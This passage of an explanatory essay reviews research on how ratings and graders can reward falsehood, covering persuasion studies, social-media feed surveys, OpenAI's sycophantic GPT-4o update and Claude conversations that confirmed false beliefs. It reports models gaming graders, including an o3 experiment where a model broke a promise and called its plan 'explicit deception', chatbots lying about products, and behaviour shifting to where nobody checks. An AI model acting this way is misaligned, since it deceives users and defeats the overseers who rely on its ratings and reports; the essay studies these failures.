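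That loss of accuracy is small, but the differences were larger when the researchers told a model to rely on facts and evidence, the most persuasive of the eight strategies they tried. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% under the others. In the combination of conditions that the researchers estimated would be most persuasive, chatbots made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, which is roughly six to seven inaccurate claims. The averages were 5.6 claims per conversation and 16.0% inaccurate, which is about one inaccurate claim.

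The evidence suggests that the falsehoods did not make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Conversations with more claims changed more minds, and models that made many claims also made more mistakes.

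False claims can therefore spread without any advantage over true ones, as long as people find both equally believable. Participants in a short conversation could hardly check twenty claims about tax or immigration, so an invented statistic counted as much as a real one. The study also shows that accuracy and persuasion can change separately. When the researchers trained the open-source models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasion didn't change significantly.

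The participants were paid, and in ordinary life few people argue with a chatbot about politics for nine minutes. The experiment also did not test ratings, since someone can change her mind and still dislike the conversation. But it bears directly on Christiano's contrast, because the reward model measured persuasion precisely but did not measure truth, and it improved only persuasion.

### Exploiting an error and intending to deceive

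Most of these results don't require any intention to deceive. A model exploits a rater's error if training has reinforced outputs that score well because of the error. It intends to deceive if it produces an output because it expects someone to form a false belief. A hoverfly resembles a wasp because birds spared its wasp-like ancestors, not because it intends to fool them. The robot hand surely didn't intend to deceive its raters either.

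The inaccurate claims in the persuasion study look like a by-product too. There is little evidence either way for the models trained by Wen and colleagues. The researchers tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed programs. It was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs when given a secret cue, but little better than chance on the RLHF model. The RLHF model may have had no internal sign of deceit, or the detector may have measured the wrong one.

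A model's stated reasons don't establish its intent. Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot reason privately in writing before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while planning to manipulate the user for his own good. This suggests intent, but earlier research had found that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Training had rewarded the harmful replies, and the chatbot may have written justifications to fit them.

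Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used a method that does not depend on the model's own account. They studied reward-seeking, by which they mean that a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and in this study it was not a human rater. Many models earn high scores without any such beliefs, so the researchers changed the beliefs and watched whether behaviour changed with them:

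1. They wrote a large set of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish without it.

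They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on whether it had learned that honesty scored well. A similar pattern appeared in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report. It also appeared on average in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents contrasted users' preferences with the leadership's, with no grader involved, behaviour changed much less over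 the training run, so it is unlikely that the late version had simply become better at absorbing documents. Højmark and colleagues' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a blunter example in which a user asked for a random odd number, a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

Breaking an explicit promise to please a grader comes closer to intentional deception than anything in the other experiments. In one transcript, which the researchers say they picked for effect, the model called its plan "explicit deception" in its reasoning and then carried it out. But reward-seeking is not the same as deception, since the same version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

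The evidence comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to human ratings, because a model can learn to predict the consistent results of a program that runs tests more easily than the preferences of thousands of raters.

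Better checking is a good remedy when a model exploits raters' errors. Adding white lines was enough to correct the robot, and showing raters the full passages might have mostly corrected the question-answering model. But better checking may only teach a reward-seeking model what the grader checks. The model could then behave well wherever it expects a grader and badly elsewhere, and still get the same scores as an honest model.

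When a model's bad behaviour moves to wherever nobody is checking, that does not prove the model is seeking reward. After Williams and colleagues added their filter, the booking chatbot switched from false confirmations to remarks about the weather. A scheming model would do the same, but the chatbot didn't need to know that the filter existed, because the filter had removed the false confirmations from its training data and left many of the remarks in.

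## Ratings in working feeds and chatbots

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and Wen and colleagues paid their readers, so neither experiment shows what happens when a company tunes a product to its own customers' ratings. Companies keep most of their tests private, but some results are public. Survey answers have improved feeds that relied mainly on engagement, but thumbs-up data probably helped make a ChatGPT update so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

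### Survey answers against clicks

In May 2019, Facebook began ranking links by whether people were likely to find them worth their time, and it added photos and videos that August (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*). In a 15-day test in 2020, it added predictions of whether people would find a post worth their time to its ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

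The survey question doesn't mention accuracy, but it probably helped because Facebook otherwise ranked posts mainly by predicted engagement, which can favour falsehoods more than people's considered answers do. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with a post as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they later say they don't like it. Sharing can also favour false stories. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites an American study in which fake news sites received 2.5% of a representative sample of clicks, but 7.0% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times.

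Suppose an accurate article gets four clicks per 100 views, while a false post insulting the other party gets nine. If 60% of readers say the article was worth their time and only 35% say this of the insult, adding survey answers to the ranking will shrink or reverse the insult's lead. But the same change will raise the ranking of a false warning like the salt video if it also gets nine clicks and 75% of its viewers say it was worth their time. The 12% covers all kinds of misinformation, so falsehoods that people believed may have made up a larger share of the remaining views.

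The test also lasted only fifteen days, which gave publishers little time to learn what kind of post earns good survey answers. Other ranking changes have had different effects in the short and long term. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

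Facebook has also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. In 2020 its analysts found that posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1% or 2%, got more "bad for the world" answers than average and fewer "good for the world" answers. If the ranking had mainly favoured posts people thought were good for the world, the most widely seen posts should have scored above average. Asking about the world lets people mark down a post they enjoyed but think will harm others. It wouldn't flag the salt video, because someone who believes the warning would think the video was saving lives.

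Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with people from seven platforms, several of whom had found that the wording of a question greatly affects users' answers. Users answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?", and "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Platforms also struggle to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used a scale with "not good" at the bottom, "good" next and "absolutely outstanding" at the top.

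Because answers depend on how a question is worded, companies have a lot of control over the result. Several have tried different wordings until the answers matched quality measures they already used. Former Facebook employees say the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen this way can be a useful signal of accuracy, but only because the company first checked them against a measure that didn't come from the survey.

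Most users see few surveys, so feeds rank posts by predicted survey answers. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers, which is close to the correlation between Amazon stars and product tests. If predictions and answers both followed normal distributions, the predictions would put two posts in the same order as the real answers about 56% of the time. Weak predictions can still be useful for choosing among many posts. Real answers for the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would average about 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect.

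Some of the gap comes from randomness in people's answers, which no model can predict. Weak predictions also limit the harm a feed can do, because it can't easily find the false posts that a particular user would rate highly. Better predictions would help it find both the posts users are right to value and the posts that mislead them.

### Better samples and new questions

*USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at TikTok, describes surveys that ask users whether they liked a video and whether it is suitable for the platform. The answers are sparse, covering fewer than one in 10,000 video views, and some users are much more willing to answer than others. To correct for this unequal willingness, TikTok predicts each user's chance of answering and divides the weight of their answer by that chance.

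For example, suppose half of a video's viewers have a 20% chance of answering a survey, and 80% of them liked the video. The other half have a 5% chance of answering, and 40% of them liked it. Of those who answer, 72% liked the video. Weighting gives more influence to the half less likely to answer and produces the correct figure, 60%.

To make up for the missing answers, TikTok trains one model on real answers, uses it to predict the answers for all other views, and trains a second model on those predictions. After TikTok launched this system, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes fell by 2.57%, and the share of surveyed users who called a video inappropriate fell by 2.06%.

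Both methods estimate what all viewers would have said, not whether the viewers were right. Yu and colleagues list hateful, violent, sexually suggestive and uninteresting content among the reasons for calling a video inappropriate, but they do not list false content.

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Meta asked users in 18 countries one of three questions about a video they had just been shown. It already used two of them in some form, "Was this video worth your time?" and "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The third, which was new, asked how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Retentive Relevance* that answers to the third question raised the accuracy of predicting who would return the next day from 78% to 83%. Answers to the other two did not improve the predictions significantly.

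Meta then used predicted answers to the new question to move videos up or down in the feed. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues list no gains in accuracy. People may report a video that offends them, but they have no reason to complain about a false warning they believe.

The new question has an advantage over asking people whether a video was useful, because they know something about their own habits. A viewer who believes the salt warning may correctly answer that she will come back for more videos like it. But Meta tested the question by how well it predicted viewers' behaviour, so the survey is closer to measuring engagement than to measuring whether a video did them any good.

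### Tweets that people said they wanted

Surveys can also show what an engagement ranking gets wrong. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then went through all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

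The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Users' judgement | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author was angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Tweet made the user angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Yet overall, users only slightly preferred its choices to the tweets they would have seen in date order, and they liked its political choices less. The algorithm's political tweets were also more hostile to users' opponents and left users feeling worse about those opponents. These results fit Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people keep looking at items they wouldn't have chosen on reflection.

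The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own answers. The ten highest-ranked tweets contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's selection. They were also less partisan and less hostile overall, but almost all of this reduction came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

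If a user sincerely says she wants to read an attack on her opponents, her answer may be good evidence of what she enjoys, but it is poor evidence that the attack is fair, because people more readily believe bad things about the other side. Milli and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the tweets, so their study can't show whether ranking by users' answers would have spread more or fewer falsehoods.

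The researchers reduced the hostility by changing how the simulated feed broke ties. Users could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", so many tweets were tied, and the feed had chosen between them at random. When it instead favoured tied tweets that were not hostile to the other side, the feed contained much less hostility and did not show users more tweets from their own side. The ranking still followed the users' answers, and settling the ties required only a judgement about hostility.

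The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them. Polite tweets from political opponents may have been rare in such a small pool, but a real feed's algorithm could search more tweets to find them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. The researchers studied each feed at only one point in time. The chronological feed may not have been neutral, because it could include tweets from people whom participants had followed on the algorithm's recommendation.

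A newer study, described in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), surveyed 715 users of X about 19 personal values and compared their answers with posts in their feeds, instead of asking them to rate the posts. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. Because users described their values without referring to any post, a misleading post couldn't directly raise its own rating. But matching posts to values wouldn't show whether the posts were true. A false warning about salt, for example, would still appear to serve a parent's concern for her family's safety.

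Feeds can also reduce unpleasant content without predicting survey answers. Northwestern (2026) reports a two-month experiment with an algorithm that ranked posts lower if they were toxic or came from very frequent posters, and higher if they were likely to start constructive discussions. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. The researchers used weekly user surveys to help evaluate the feed, not to rank posts.

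### Less misinformation, but no measured change in beliefs

If ratings push some falsehoods up a feed, the harm depends partly on how they affect the people who see them. Cunningham and colleagues note that even large ranking changes usually shift broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In a study of the 2020 American election, researchers tested the effect of misinformation more directly by removing most posts from sources that had repeatedly published it.

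Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, first measured how much content from such sources people saw. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, gives some of the figures in a commentary republished by the University of Technology Sydney. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. But 23% of users received nearly 80% of this content, and for the most exposed 2.5%, it made up about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups.

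The researchers then removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of their nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months. Exposure to the sources fell by about 70% on both Facebook and Instagram. On each platform, they measured ten outcomes, including belief in false claims, ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarisation and trust in the media. They found no measurable effects, even among people who had previously seen a lot of content from untrustworthy sources, though the estimates for this group were less precise.

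This is fairly good evidence that a modest change in a feed won't quickly change the average user's beliefs. Facebook's "worth your time" test reduced views of misinformation by only 12% for 15 days, so it probably had no noticeable effect on beliefs either. Magdalena Wojcieszak, who co-wrote the study, told the University of Warsaw that people who see such content already have strong views, which may lead them to seek it out.

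Rizoiu lists several reasons not to conclude that misinformation is harmless:

- The researchers removed a source's posts only if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it publishing falsehoods at least twice. Misleading posts by other sources remained.
- Facebook was already using 63 emergency measures to reduce misinformation around the election, so people in the comparison group also had unusually clean feeds.
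- The change removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, which is little compared with everything else that shapes political views.
- Everyone in the experiment had volunteered, and such people may not be typical.

Twelve of the thirty authors work or have worked at Meta, though the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

Average beliefs could also fail to show serious harm to a few people. If removing the posts changed one belief by a full standard deviation in one in every 200 participants, the average for the treated half would change by 0.005 standard deviations. With 8,000 people in each half, chance alone would typically produce a difference about three times as large. And a survey of political beliefs wouldn't detect someone who gave up iodised salt after a false warning.

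The result also cannot show what happens without fact-checkers, because the researchers relied on them to identify untrustworthy sources. In the United States, Meta ended third-party fact-checking in April 2025 and now relies on Community Notes, which often appear after a post has spread.

### How thumbs-up data helped make ChatGPT more flattering

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. Over the next two days it became clear that the updated model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

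OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the role of ratings. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which may measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

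OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably made the problem worse. This fits the experiments in which people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and what it remembered about users, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

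Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful when a company combines them. Suppose an honest reply's total score is 0.4 points higher than a flattering one's, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15. The honest reply still leads by 0.25 after any one change and by 0.1 after any two. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.05, and further training will make flattering replies more common.

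OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem before release. The model did well on standard evaluations of its behaviour, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Because thumbs-up data had helped train the model, those ratings were a poor way to find out whether it had learned to earn approval at the expense of honesty.

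Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the positive numbers and released the update because users had liked it. It now regards this as the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block future releases over concerns about behaviour, even if users' ratings looked good.

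User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release, when it realised something was wrong. Users can recognise excessive praise, at least when it is extreme. OpenAI also says a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. Similarly, lay readers rarely rejected medical answers, but their rejections were more informative than their approval.

OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but less with falsehoods they never discover. A user who trusts a mistaken answer about her health may still be satisfied with it a year later.

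OpenAI's account is the best public evidence that users' ratings can contribute to serious sycophancy in a widely used chatbot. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. But the company called its explanation an early assessment, and it reported no experiment with the thumbs-up data alone. It also didn't count how many users had come to believe something false, so its account doesn't show how much the sycophancy misled people.

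### Claude users who gave a thumbs-up to false beliefs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude had misled people or led them to act against their own values. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. Other copies of Claude read and classified the conversations, so the researchers could study them without reading private messages.

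The researchers distinguished conversations that could mislead someone from those in which the person showed signs of having been misled. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues were spying on him. If he then wrote that Claude had opened his eyes, or acted on the suspicion, the researchers could treat this as evidence that he had adopted a false belief. They made similar distinctions for moral judgements and for actions, such as sending a former partner a message that Claude had written.

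They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in such conversations with the average across all rated conversations, using a sample of more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025.

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Claude's replies could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
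| The user had made a value judgement that didn't reflect his or her values | Well below average |
| The user had taken an action that didn't reflect his or her values | Well below average |

People who regretted an action had usually seen what it led to. Some had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives and then been rejected or made an argument worse. They wrote things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, even when this had lost them money or damaged their relationships. They had no reason to lower their ratings, because they still thought Claude had told them the truth.

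The ratings differ partly because of how the researchers identified the cases. They could recognise a distorted action when the user expressed regret, and a false belief when the user thanked Claude for revealing the truth. People who regret following advice will rate it poorly, and grateful people will rate the conversation highly. The low-rated group would leave out anyone who acted against their values without realising it. The table therefore supports the claim that ratings depend on what people know at the time more strongly than the claim that false beliefs always earn higher ratings than bad actions.

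Claude seldom started these beliefs. In conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting a user's view of reality, Claude's most common problem was validating what the user already thought, and it rarely made up facts. Users asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. A chatbot can confirm a different false belief for each user, while the man in the salt video gives everyone the same warning.

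Such cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the researchers found signs of an adopted false belief in 0.048% and of a distorted action in 0.018%. They found no distorted value judgements in that sample, so the low ratings for such judgements may rest on few conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure they use for illustration, 0.048% would be 48,000. These rates also miss people who were misled but said nothing about it in the conversation.

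The numbers also depend on the classifier's accuracy. More than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, and a one-level error can make a mild case count as moderate. Errors matter more when counting something rare. If the classifier wrongly found an adopted false belief in one of every 2,000 conversations, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

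It is harder to generalise from the ratings to all users, because users chose whether to rate a conversation. Someone who feels that Claude has revealed a conspiracy may be especially keen to press thumbs-up. In the rated conversations, signs that Claude might distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions became more common during 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this came from newer models, changes in how people used Claude or changes in who gave ratings. For example, if better models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would leave ratings to complain about them, and troubling conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

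The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies. A user might have liked an honest answer just as much if Claude had been equally patient and sympathetic, so the falsehoods may not be why conversations with false beliefs were rated highly. But the people who chose to rate these conversations didn't rate them low enough to reveal the problem.

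### Whether the preference model passed the problem on

Sharma and colleagues also tested an alternative to training a chatbot directly on thumbs-up ratings: a standard preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that could distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted 32 replies to each, and the researchers examined which drafts the preference model scored highest.

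Choosing the highest-scoring draft from a larger set barely changed how often such replies appeared. They would have become more common if the preference model had tended to score them higher than other replies, and rarer if it had scored them lower. By Shapira and colleagues' rule, a trait spreads during training if it is positively correlated with the score, so training on this preference model's scores would have done little to spread or remove the problem in these conversations.

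This is more reassuring than the thumbs-up data, but it also means the preference model gave users little protection. If a chatbot already tends to confirm false beliefs, a neutral score won't correct that tendency. The test used artificial conversations and counted a direct answer to a moral question as a potential problem, though some users may reasonably want one. The results therefore don't show how often the preference model would favour a false answer in ordinary use.

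### Why ratings helped Facebook's feed and harmed ChatGPT

Facebook added survey answers to a ranking based largely on engagement, while OpenAI added thumbs-up data to training that already used a better signal. An example with invented figures shows why the same ratings can help in the first case and do harm in the second. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of 0.1 with ratings, −0.1 with clicks and 0.4 with scores from careful checking, and that the three signals vary by the same amount and are unrelated to one another.

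| What the system uses | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clicks only | −0.10 |
| Clicks and ratings, with equal weight | 0.00 |
| Checked scores only | 0.40 |
| Checked scores and ratings, with equal weight | 0.35 |
| Checked scores and ratings, with four times as much weight on checked scores | 0.41 |

Ratings are a better signal than clicks, but giving them as much weight as checked scores makes the system less accurate. Giving them a smaller weight helps slightly, because even weak evidence adds some information. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each signal, but it said the new changes diluted a better signal, which resembles the fourth row. Its view that user feedback is often useful is consistent with the last row.

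The table assumes that ratings have at least a weak positive correlation with accuracy. If a system mostly produces convincing falsehoods, the correlation can be negative, and giving ratings more weight then does harm. This is more likely when each person rates something written for her. A false political post reaches many people, and those who recognise the falsehood or dislike its tone can lower its average rating. When a chatbot confirms one user's mistaken belief, only she sees and rates the reply, so nobody who knows better can lower its rating.

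Ratings of ChatGPT and Claude may be less representative than Facebook's, because Facebook surveyed a small random sample of users, while the chatbots' users chose whether to give a thumbs-up.

Facebook counted views of misinformation, whereas OpenAI noticed a change in its model's behaviour but never measured how the change affected accuracy. No company has published a test that adds the same survey to a feed and a chatbot and checks the accuracy of both.

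## Tests of better-informed ratings

Companies can try to correct for misled raters by asking people again once they know more, asking a different question, helping people check what they rate, or relying on someone else's judgement. Researchers have tested versions of all four. Each shifts some trust from the misled rater to another source, so it matters what that source is and how it could be better informed.

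### Ratings given after the outcome

Someone who rates a chatbot's shopping advice on the spot has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and her guess depends partly on what the chatbot has just told her. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the value of the advice according to this guess its foresight value. They contrast it with hindsight value, which comes from a simulation of what happens next:

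foresight value = average benefit over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is

hindsight value = the same average, weighted by how likely each one is according to a simulator that has not seen the chatbot's reply

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. In the study's scoring, buying a set without the required feature is worth −1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying the cheapest suitable set is worth 1. If the chatbot falsely claims that set A is 8K and the shopper is 90% sure it is telling the truth, the expected value of buying set A is positive for the shopper, but the actual value is −1.

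| Chatbot's reply | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| "Set A is 8K" (false) | 0.8 | −1 |
| "None of these is 8K" (true) | 0 | 0 |

Training rewards the lie if it uses the first column and the truth if it uses the second. This holds even if the simulator makes some mistakes. If it wrongly treats set A as 8K with probability e, the lie's hindsight value is 2e − 1, which is negative when e is below one half. The chatbot can't raise e by lying more skilfully, because the lie is never part of the simulator's input.

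In Liang and colleagues' training experiments, a language model played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings, so nobody had to wait for real purchases or suffer from bad advice. When they trained a chatbot on ratings given before the outcome, its satisfaction scores rose throughout training while the true benefit to shoppers fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When the simulated shopper saw the outcome before rating, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

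The researchers then tested chatbots trained in each way with 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, asked one of the chatbots about products whose features were hidden, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from one to five. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

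| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference of 0.05 in the first row could easily be due to chance. If it is real, a company would need about 6,000 users per chatbot to detect it reliably, and would then choose the chatbot that left people worse off.

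Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. The participants came from the same pool and answered the same question, so the most likely reason is that the second chatbot had learned to earn high ratings with false claims. A company might therefore get better evidence from immediate ratings if it stopped training on them.

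The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 happened because the researchers told buyers the truth. A viewer who throws out her salt after the false warning isn't told that it was false. If her family stays healthy, she may think the warning was right, and her hindsight rating could be higher than her first.

Participants who bought nothing also learned nothing new, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good television would keep its rating, much as the booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study was not penalized for talking people out of their trips. The scenarios were also unusually easy to judge, since each product either had the required feature or lacked it. Participants were shopping to meet someone else's requirement, with no money at stake.

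Hindsight simulation shifts trust to the source of the outcome. In the shopping study, that source was a table of product features, which is about as reliable as a source can be. A simulator would need the information that salt contains no glass to show the believer what follows from throwing out her salt, and a platform with such a simulator could use it to check the video directly. Simulation still has an advantage over a plain fact-check when values are involved, because it gives the rater the facts and lets her decide how much the outcome matters. This should reassure people worried about paternalism.

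### Ratings given weeks later

A simpler approach is to ask people again later. *Design Sketches* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes feeds that people would still be happy to have viewed weeks later. Users would report after a few days which items had been worthwhile, and occasionally give longer interviews. The feed would combine their answers with data on what they are naturally drawn to, so that no single measure dominates. Forethought presents this as a rough sketch, and nobody has tested it.

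Delay should help with items that people choose on impulse, because the temptation has passed by the time they answer. It helps with a false belief only if some people learn the truth in the meantime. In the earlier example with invented figures, 80% of viewers believed the salt video, and it lost first place once that share fell below about 76%. The video would therefore lose first place if one believer in 19 discovered the mistake and lowered her rating before the second survey. If 95% of viewers believed it at first, about one believer in five would have to do so. For a credence good, even one in 19 may be more than we can expect.

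Forethought also doubts how well people can judge in retrospect which content was useful to them. One reason for this doubt is that some of Forer's students later remembered giving lower ratings than they had.

Regret is easier to interpret than continued approval. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests that when a meaningful number of users regret their time on a platform, it is failing their long-term preferences. The absence of regret is much weaker evidence that a platform is serving its users well. For example, most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs knew of nothing to regret.

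The institute also suggests that small groups of users could study a feed intensively and that the platform could apply their conclusions to everyone. Unlike survey respondents, such a group could hear from a chemist. Its ratings would be better informed, but whoever chose the speakers would have a good deal of power over those ratings.

None of these methods shows how a user would have fared with a different feed. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) proposes that platforms find out by exempting a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publishing the combined results and letting an independent party audit them. The exempt users would provide the comparison that the METR programmers and the calculus students lacked. But platforms would still have to choose which outcome to measure. If a platform measures only satisfaction, a redesign that shows people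 more false warnings they are grateful for will look like a success even after 12 months.

### A trust button beside the like button

A platform can also change what it asks raters without changing when it asks them. A "like" may mean that a post was funny, moving or supportive of the rater's side, and people learn to seek likes whether or not their posts are true. Globig, Holtz and Sharot (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation*, tested making social rewards depend on accuracy, for example by adding "trust" and "distrust" buttons. In six experiments with 951 people, this led participants to share more true posts relative to false ones.

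Later experiments with simulated Facebook feeds had similar results. Participants gave more trusts to accurate posts than to inaccurate ones, and their politics had less effect on their trusts than on their likes. Even among posts that went against their politics, they were three times as likely to trust an accurate post as an inaccurate one. If half the posts in a feed are accurate, a post trusted by one participant whose politics it goes against has a 75% chance of being accurate.

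Receiving trusts instead of likes also changed what participants shared. Those rewarded with likes shared more of the interesting posts, including false ones. Those rewarded with trusts shared more of the accurate posts, even dull ones, and fewer of the interesting false ones. The effect was stronger after feedback on 80 posts than on 16, so participants seem to have been learning what earned a trust.

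People in these experiments didn't become better at recognising falsehoods. The paper on the later experiments lists changing rewards as a way to limit the spread of misinformation without improving people's ability to tell true from false. The button uses knowledge that users already have and that a like button doesn't capture. It works best on posts that people share even though they half suspect the content is false. In a survey of social media users, 51% agreed that they would reshare something possibly inaccurate if they thought their network would enjoy it.

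A viewer who believes the salt video may hesitate to "like" it because it is about ground glass, but she would readily press "trust". The ratio of three is an average over many posts, and it could be below one for a convincing post.

Displaying the number of trusts lets users accept a well-trusted post without checking it, as they would accept a friend's tip about a restaurant. Supporters of the button see this as an advantage, but it means the count can overstate the evidence. If ten people judge a post for themselves and 90 more trust it because of the count, the 100 trusts contain only ten people's worth of evidence. A platform could avoid this by hiding the count until a user has given her own answer, though a hidden count would be less of a reward to the person who posted.

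No major social media platform has adopted the button. Nobody in the experiments had a reason to organise false trusts, but on a real platform people would have a reason to buy trusts if they raised a post's ranking.

### AI critics

With the remedies so far, raters have to notice errors by themselves. Since 2022, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have tried giving raters an AI assistant that looks for errors.

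In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws that their critiques didn't mention, so raters can't assume a summary is sound because a critique reports no flaws.

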